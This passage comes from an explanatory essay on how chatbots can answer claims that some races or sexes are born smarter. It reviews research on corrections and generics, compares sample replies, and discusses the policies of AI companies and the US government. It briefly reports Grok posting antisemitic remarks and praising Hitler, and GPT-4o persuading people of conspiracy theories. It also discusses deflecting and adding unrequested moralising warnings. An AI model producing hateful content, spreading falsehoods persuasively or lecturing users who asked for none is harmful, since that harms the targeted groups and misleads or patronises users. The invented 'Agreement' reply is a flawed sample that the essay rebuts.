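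This experiment measured beliefs about natural ability, so it is more relevant to essentialist claims than most research on corrections. Chestnut and Markman found the same pattern for verbal ability, where the stereotype favours girls. When asked directly, participants said that such sentences weren't biased towards either sex. Reviewers asked to flag biased replies might therefore miss them.

The sentence can also suggest a difference where people had no stereotype. *How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar effects for abilities with no stereotype attached, such as snapping one's fingers, and for an invented ability called "yuzzing". *Just as good* (Chestnut, Zhang and Markman, 2021) examines how children learn from such sentences.

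Holmes and colleagues repeated the maths experiment with 597 adults and asked which part of the summary had influenced them most. About 29% didn't mention the sentences comparing girls and boys. In this group, 77% of those who read that girls do as well as boys said boys were naturally better, compared with 35% of those who read that boys do as well as girls. Among people who did mention the sentences, the figures were 51% and 29%. Many of them had probably noticed what the wording implied and rejected it.

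The researchers also measured how well people pick up implications. Participants read about a journalist who privately believed that one invented group, the Arigans, ran better than another, the Balurians, but had to report that the two had performed equally well. They then chose the sentence the journalist would be more likely to write. People who correctly chose "Balurians are just as good as Arigans" were more likely to follow the wording in the maths task. So these people understood what a speaker who phrases the sentence about girls and boys that way might think, rather than misreading it.

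Another experiment compared children from Montana and Wyoming, and participants had no strong expectations about either group's maths ability. When Montana was the standard of comparison, 65% chose its children as naturally better, compared with 43% when it wasn't. A speaker can apparently offset this implication with a gesture, as in *Gesture counteracts gender stereotypes conveyed through subtle linguistic cues* (2025), where the speaker held two palms at the same height while saying that girls are as good as boys. A chatbot that replies in text has to offset it through wording.

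"Black people are just as intelligent as white people" has the same structure, with white people as the standard. These experiments on ability didn't compare races, so applying their results to race is a guess, though a reasonable one. Changing the sentence to "equally intelligent" removes the standard. But while the maths study had found equal scores, average IQ scores do differ between racial groups in the United States, and a user will probably take "equally intelligent" as a denial of those figures. The chatbot can avoid the comparison by explaining what the scores can and can't show.

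A plain denial such as "No, girls don't hate maths" is still a generic, and it still treats being a girl as relevant to whether someone likes maths. If listeners learn from a generic mainly that the category matters, they could learn that from the denial too.

### Extending the claim or giving exceptions

Another way to answer a stereotype is to change which people it covers. Allaway and colleagues took 227 offensive online posts, each paired with a stereotype it implied, and used a program to write five replies to each stereotype. The stereotypes concerned 25 groups, most often Black people and women. Every reply began by pointing out that the statement was a generalisation about the group. The table shows how each reply continued for the stereotype that Black people don't work.

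| Kind of reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Extends the trait to people in general | "Lots of people don't work." |
| Extends the trait to another group | "White folks may also not work." |
| Gives subgroups as exceptions | Black businessmen and Black film stars work |
| Gives individuals as exceptions | Barack Obama and Usain Bolt work |
| Calls for tolerance | "All groups of people deserve tolerance." |

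Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, acted as content moderators and chose the two replies they thought most effective. They liked the first kind best and the two kinds of exception least. The call for tolerance was the second most common first choice, although it doesn't address the stereotype.

The crowdworkers who said they agreed with the stereotype were even keener than the others on extending the trait to people in general, and less keen on exceptions and the call for tolerance. Their weaker support for the call matters because they resemble the chatbot's user more closely than the others do.

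Allaway and colleagues sometimes describe the popular replies as more effective, but they measured only which replies people preferred, not whether a reply changed anyone's belief. The program's exceptions also contained many mistakes, such as listing Michael Jackson and Ryan Reynolds as Ethiopians. When the researchers left out the replies that crowdworkers had marked as incorrect, exceptions were still the least popular, but they need to be tested with accurate examples.

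Another reason to doubt that exceptions weaken a stereotype is that people can treat them as special cases. In 1995 the psychologists Ziva Kunda and Kathryn Oleson had participants read about an introverted lawyer, who didn't fit the stereotype that lawyers are outgoing. Some also learned the size of his firm. Firm size has little to do with personality, but it gave these participants an excuse to think of him as a special kind of lawyer, and they changed their view of lawyers less than participants who weren't told it. People have many more excuses to treat a famous physicist as a special case, such as a gifted family, an unusual school or genius.

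Extending the trait to people outside the group works by denying that it is special to the group. Allaway and colleagues say this fits experiments by Emily Foster-Hanson, Sarah-Jane Leslie and Marjorie Rhodes on correcting generics for children. If a child says that girls like dolls, a parent might answer that lots of children like dolls, which makes being a girl a weaker sign of liking dolls. The method suits claims such as "this group is lazy" or "this group is vain", but not claims that rank groups, such as "some races are born smarter".

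A chatbot could say that the same explanation applies to every group, including the user's own, rather than that every group has the trait. For example, it could say that any population's average score can rise or fall with its circumstances, and mention countries whose scores rose within a generation. This approach is an inference from the research on generics, and no trial has compared it with other replies.

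### Four replies to the same message

The replies below are invented. Each answers "Some races are just born smarter. The IQ data prove it."

| Kind | Reply |
|---|---|
| Agreement | "Average IQ scores do differ between races, and IQ is highly heritable, so genes probably explain part of the gap." |
| Deflection | "Intelligence is a sensitive subject. Every community has its own talents, and that's worth celebrating." |
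| Blunt denial | "That's false. Black people are just as intelligent as white people, and there are plenty of brilliant Black scientists." |
| Evidence-based correction | "The IQ data don't prove that some races are born smarter. There are gaps in average scores, but a gap looks the same whether genes or circumstances caused it. Circumstances can change scores a lot: in many countries the average rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, which is too fast for genes to explain. Researchers have also looked for a genetic cause of the gaps between races and haven't found one. Which data were you thinking of?" |

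The agreement sounds careful, and its first two statements are true, but the conclusion after "so" doesn't follow, because heritability within groups doesn't show why their averages differ. The deflection doesn't address the claim, and "every community has its own talents" is itself close to essentialist.

The blunt denial has a much better conclusion than the first reply, but gives no evidence about causes. It also names two races when the user hadn't named any, makes one the standard, and ends with exceptions the user can dismiss. If the user then posts a table of average scores, the model will have to explain what it meant by "just as intelligent".

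The next table goes through the correction sentence by sentence. None of the findings comes from a test of this reply, so the last column lists the assumptions behind each choice.

| Sentence | Finding behind it | What is inference |
|---|---|---|
| "The IQ data don't prove that some races are born smarter." | Wahlheim and colleagues found that corrections lasted best when they repeated the false claim, labelled it false and added the truth. | They studied unfamiliar headlines, not beliefs about groups. Making the data the subject of the sentence, instead of a race, is an untested way to avoid a denied generic. |
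| "There are gaps in average scores, but a gap looks the same whether genes or circumstances caused it." | Wack and colleagues found that people remembered confirmed truths well. | They studied claims about the Olympics. It is a guess that admitting the gap earns trust, and that joining it to the point about causes helps people remember both. |
| "Circumstances can change scores a lot: in many countries the average rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, which is too fast for genes to explain." | Nyhan lists corrections that offer another cause among those that improve accuracy. In Vasilyeva's experiments, cues about circumstances made children less essentialist. | The corrections concerned factual beliefs, and the children learned about an invented ball game. Nobody has tested rising IQ scores as a correction. |
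| "Researchers have also looked for a genetic cause of the gaps between races and haven't found one." | Debunking dialogues lost about two-thirds of their effect when the model gave no evidence. | Those dialogues were about conspiracy theories. A suspicious user may not accept what researchers have found. |
| "Which data were you thinking of?" | A single message that answered people's own reasons kept most of the effect of a full debunking dialogue. | Those people had already explained their reasons. Many chatbot users may ignore the question. |

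The correction leaves out how heritable IQ is, although the user may well bring it up next. Including it would lengthen the reply to answer an argument the user hasn't made yet. If the user replies that IQ runs in families, the model can agree that genes contribute to differences between individuals, then use the example of the same seed planted in rich and poor soil.

The order of the sentences is also a judgment call. A user who reads only the first two will still see what is wrong with the inference from the scores. A user with a particular study in mind might be better served by a reply that starts with it, but the model can't do that until the user names the study.

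## Should a model correct a user who has not asked for it?

The user who wrote "Some races are just born smarter. The IQ data prove it" made a claim without asking for anything. Some people think a model shouldn't volunteer evidence in reply. AI companies and the US government have written rules that bear on this, and for this message those rules conflict less than one might expect from the public arguments about "woke" chatbots.

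### What the companies ask of their models

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) explains why the company has reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), models should still approach questions objectively by default. A user can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one just because it can guess what they would like to hear. The user who cites "the IQ data" clearly has an opinion, but hasn't asked the model to answer from that perspective.

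The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec explains this default in detail. It told models to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support on factual questions (OpenAI, 2025). On most moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, they should describe the main views without taking a side. The facts in a reply should stay the same whatever opinion the user expresses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar in both philosophy and practice.

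One of the Spec's examples, in which a user remarks that the Earth is flat, closely resembles the message about race. OpenAI prefers the model to reply that scientists agree the Earth is roughly a sphere and ask why the user brought it up. If the user says the horizon looks flat, the model explains why and mentions that a departing ship's hull disappears before its masts. If the user only insists, the model repeats that scientists disagree and adds that it isn't there to persuade anyone. OpenAI rejects a reply that apologises and refuses to endorse the claim.

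A model that followed this pattern would correct the user unasked, then drop the subject if they weren't interested. But the first reply in the example relies entirely on the authority of scientists. The model would do better to include some evidence in that reply, for users who distrust scientists or leave after reading it. OpenAI may have revised this guidance since, because its *Model Release Notes* record an August 2026 update on how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

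OpenAI has been wary of persuasion from the start. The blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec* lists "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the defaults in the first Spec, from 2024. Under the 2025 version, a model may explain that a theory has no evidence behind it, but shouldn't try to persuade the user unless they ask, as in "Taxes are bad. Change my mind." This restriction probably doesn't make corrections much less effective, since informing people worked as well as persuading them in *Just the Facts*.

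Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, puts more weight on good character than on rules of action, as Mowshowitz notes. Anthropic asks Claude to volunteer information that the user would probably want, unless something else outweighs this. On divisive political questions, Claude should be balanced and generally keep its opinions to itself, but it should also avoid "false balance" and state plainly what the evidence clearly shows. In response to the message about race, Claude should therefore correct the inference from test scores but stay out of any argument about how schools should spend their money.

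In November 2025 Anthropic also published a test of political even-handedness. The test gave models pairs of requests for the same kind of help from opposite political sides, then compared the quality of the two replies. This is a sensible way to compare how a model treats rival policies, but a poor one for a pair such as "explain why genes cause the racial gap in IQ scores" and "explain why the gap doesn't show that genes are the cause", because a model would score well by defending both with equal confidence.

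In early July 2025, xAI added a line to the published instructions for its chatbot, Grok, telling it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, provided they were "well substantiated". Within days, Grok's account on X was praising Hitler and posting antisemitic remarks, and xAI removed the line. The company later blamed some outdated instructions, including one that told Grok to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering. If that explanation is right, imitating users did more damage than the line about political correctness.

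Read literally, the line wouldn't have justified agreeing with the message about race, because the claim isn't well substantiated. But the model has to judge whether a claim is substantiated, and a careless reader would take a table of national IQs as good evidence. Warning a model only against timidity probably makes it judge less carefully.

### What the US government asks

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It covers language models that federal agencies buy, so it doesn't govern private conversations, though companies may well sell agencies much the same models as everyone else. It tells agencies to buy only models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully, prioritising scientific inquiry and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means not manipulating answers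 in favour of dogmas, and the order's main example of a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion. In December 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write these principles into their contracts and to update their procurement policies by March 2026.

In the order, Trump complains that models suppress or distort facts about race and sex. A model that denied the gap in average test scores would fit that complaint, but telling the user that the gap proves an inborn difference would also break the truth-seeking principle, because the gap doesn't prove this.

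An earlier order, from March 2025, concerned museums and monuments, not AI, but in it Trump criticised a sculpture exhibition at the Smithsonian American Art Museum for promoting the view that race is a social construct and not a biological reality. A company that wants federal contracts might therefore hesitate to let its model call race a social construct, although most geneticists would accept some version of the statement. The model can correct the user without that phrase, because the correction is about the cause of a gap in scores. The more likely harm is that a cautious company also makes its model neutral about the cause, which neither order requires.

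### Correcting by default

People who want models to correct such claims unasked can appeal to honesty. OpenAI counts it as lying by omission when a model deliberately withholds information that would materially change the user's understanding. They can also cite the philosopher David Lewis, who pointed out in 1979 that when a speaker takes something for granted and nobody objects, the conversation continues as if everyone had accepted it. Suppose a user asks, "Since some races are born smarter, which countries will have the best engineers in 2050?" A model that simply lists countries has tacitly accepted the claim about race. The philosopher Rae Langton uses the term "blocking" for an objection that prevents this, which can be as short as "The first part isn't right, but here is what might matter for engineering."

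The other reason is that the people the claim is about aren't in the conversation. If a teacher thinks some of her pupils were born slow and a model doesn't correct her, the pupils will never see that chat. The case for not correcting a mistaken belief would be stronger if the belief affected only the person who held it.

A model that corrects people by default will sometimes correct a true statement, because models make mistakes too. It could also become unbearable, because most long messages contain something questionable. A workable default is probably to correct only claims that are clearly false or unsupported, and only when they are the point of the message or affect what the user is about to do.

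The Spec gives an example in which a user in a chat asks the model to add type labels to code that contains a bug. OpenAI wants the model to add the labels, leave the bug and mention it afterwards. A model could treat an essay the same way. If a user wants the spelling checked and one sentence claims that women are born bad at maths, the model can fix the spelling, leave the sentence alone and add a note that the evidence doesn't support the claim.

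### Answering only what the user asked

The opposing view begins with the argument that people should have access to ideas. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, endorses "intellectual freedom", meaning that AI should help people explore and debate without arbitrary restrictions. Someone may want to hear the strongest hereditarian argument to understand a relative, to write a rebuttal, or because they find it plausible. They should be able to get it without being treated as a suspect. Under the 2025 Spec, a model asked to argue that Stalin was a good leader should do so, while noting that his policies killed millions.

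Unwanted commentary can also be insulting. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day, and the bad reply turns into a call for critical reflection on the nation's history. Similarly, if someone asks for average PISA scores by country, a warning about racism would answer a claim about genes that they didn't make.

A model that corrects people for their own good may also begin to decide things for them. Mowshowitz quotes a passage in the October 2026 Spec against a model "substituting its own judgment" for the user's. As a compromise, OpenAI lets the model raise information the user might be glad of on reflection, for example before they send an angry email, but the model must not treat its guess about what they would decide as their decision. In reply to the IQ message, the model could mention that average scores have risen too fast for genes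 to explain, and let the user draw the conclusion.

This view is hard to apply to the message, because the user has not asked a question. Whatever the model writes will agree with the claim, avoid it or respond to it. Answering the user's argument arguably shows more respect than humouring them, and they can still read Jensen.

Out of respect for the user, a model should stop correcting them once they have heard the evidence and want to talk about something else, though it need not say they were right. A harder case is the user who writes "just take my side from now on". The 2025 Spec lets users explicitly override its default of objectivity. Someone who asks for a one-sided argument knows what they are getting, but if the setting persists, a month later they may have forgotten it and take the model's agreement as evidence. A partial remedy, suggested by one reader's comment on *On OpenAI's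 Model Spec*, is for the model to say when it is being persuasive.

### Presenting the claim as disputed

Scientists have been confidently wrong about race before. In the early twentieth century many respected biologists supported eugenics, and a chatbot that repeated the expert opinion of 1920 would have told people that some races were inferior. That is a good reason not to want a company to declare questions closed. Neutrality may also protect users' trust, because a chatbot is less persuasive to people who have read that it is biased against their party. And some researchers do still defend the hereditarian hypothesis.

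But neutrality suits disputes about values better than disputes about evidence. No experiment can show how much a school should spend on its slowest readers, so a company has no special authority to decide that for everyone. Researchers can investigate the cause of a gap in test scores, and they have. If a model says only that "experts disagree", many users will assume the two sides are about evenly matched. OpenAI asks its models to give each view attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how well the evidence supports it, which rules out this reply.

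| Claim | What could settle it | What a model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Average IQ scores differ between races in the United States | Test data, which confirm it | Say that it is true |
| The gap exists because some races are born smarter | Evidence about causes, which doesn't support it | Say so, and admit that research can't rule out a small genetic contribution in either direction |
| Universities should take race into account in admissions | Partly evidence about the effects, partly a judgment about fairness | Give the evidence and describe the main moral positions |
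| Less intelligent people should have fewer rights | No finding about intelligence | Say that it is wrong, as OpenAI asks models to do about slavery |

Values affect how people assess evidence. Someone who thinks it would be disastrous to wrongly accept a claim about race will want more proof of it, and a hereditarian could fairly complain if critics demanded proof from only one side. A model can avoid this by holding environmental explanations to the same standard. Nobody has shown exactly which circumstances produce the gap between Black and White Americans, or how much each contributes, and the model should admit this if the user asks. The user's claim that the data prove an inborn cause is still false.

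### Accurate persuasion by a few companies

Even someone who accepts all of this might not want a handful of companies correcting everybody. OpenAI refers to systems that interact with hundreds of millions of people. If one in a thousand of 500 million users made a claim like this in a year, that would be 500,000 conversations, far more than the number of students in all the trials of genetics lessons. A popular model that explained heritability badly would repeat the mistake to everyone who raised the subject, while a teacher who made the same mistake would mislead one class.

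The worry remains even if every correction is accurate, because the company still chooses which falsehoods to correct. A model that corrected only the misconceptions popular with conservatives could shift an electorate without stating anything false. A company that learns to talk people out of false beliefs also learns something about persuading them of false ones, since GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories about as effectively as it refuted them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues against AI whose control is "concentrated in the hands of a few", but OpenAI writes the defaults for all its users. Anthropic's constitution raises a related concern, that Claude could have an outsized effect on society by nudging so many people towards its own views.

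A company can't avoid this influence by telling its model not to correct users, because agreement and deflection can also affect what users believe. But it can limit its power by publishing its rules, so that outsiders can object to them. It can also have its model inform people without pressing them to agree. This may also keep replies more accurate, since models pushed to pack in persuasive facts became less accurate. Finally, it can apply one standard to every group, so that "White people are born greedy" and "men are violent by nature" get the same treatment as similar claims about Black people or women.

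Outsiders could check this last point with a test like Anthropic's paired requests, sending a model equally unsupported claims about different groups to see whether it corrects all of them with the same firmness. Identical treatment is the right goal here because the claims in each pair have equally little evidence.

### How the situation changes the duty

A student who asks "Are some races born smarter?" has asked for the evidence, so giving it is not an unsolicited correction. If another student has to defend the hereditarian side in a class debate, the model can write a good speech and then list the strongest rebuttals, because the other team will use them. The rebuttals give the student the same information as a correction would, in a form that helps with the assignment.

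Jokes seldom need correcting. If someone writes "My husband's from Yorkshire, so being stingy is in his DNA", a paragraph on heritability would be accurate but ridiculous. If the joke depends on a race being stupid, the model can decline to make another like it without lecturing. If the user then writes "But seriously, it's true, isn't it?", the model should answer because the user has now asked.

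A novelist might want a speech for a doctor in 1925 who believes in eugenics. OpenAI tells its models to help with creative work without imposing an objective point of view. The speech should be convincing, and the book would suffer if the doctor kept pointing out weaknesses in his own argument. If the novelist asks, outside the story, whether the doctor's figures are real, the model should answer truthfully. It should also be careful about attributing invented results to real scientists, because a reader could post the passage as history.

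A model's duty to correct a user is strongest when the user is about to act on the belief. Suppose a hiring manager writes, "Brazilians are naturally unpunctual, so write me a rule that filters them out." Rejecting applicants because of their national origin is illegal in many countries, and OpenAI tells its models not to help with illicit plans, though they may explain the possible consequences without shaming the person. The model can refuse to write the rule, but the manager may still hold the belief and can reject Brazilians without the model's help, so the model should also address the belief. It could point out that references from an applicant's last job are much better evidence of punctuality than nationality is.

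Sometimes the user belongs to the group they are describing. A Black student who writes "I failed calculus again, maybe we're just not born for maths" is probably hoping that someone will disagree. Opening the reply by confirming a gap in average scores would be accurate but cruel. A better reply would start by saying that failing the exam is no evidence about what anyone was born with, then offer to go through the questions. Other people essentialise their own group with pride, as in "We Igbo are born traders". When a user says they are proud of their race, OpenAI suggests asking which aspects they celebrate most. A model can take a similar interest in Igbo trading without agreeing that anyone is born to it, and if the user asks whether it really is inborn, the model should give them the same facts as anyone else.
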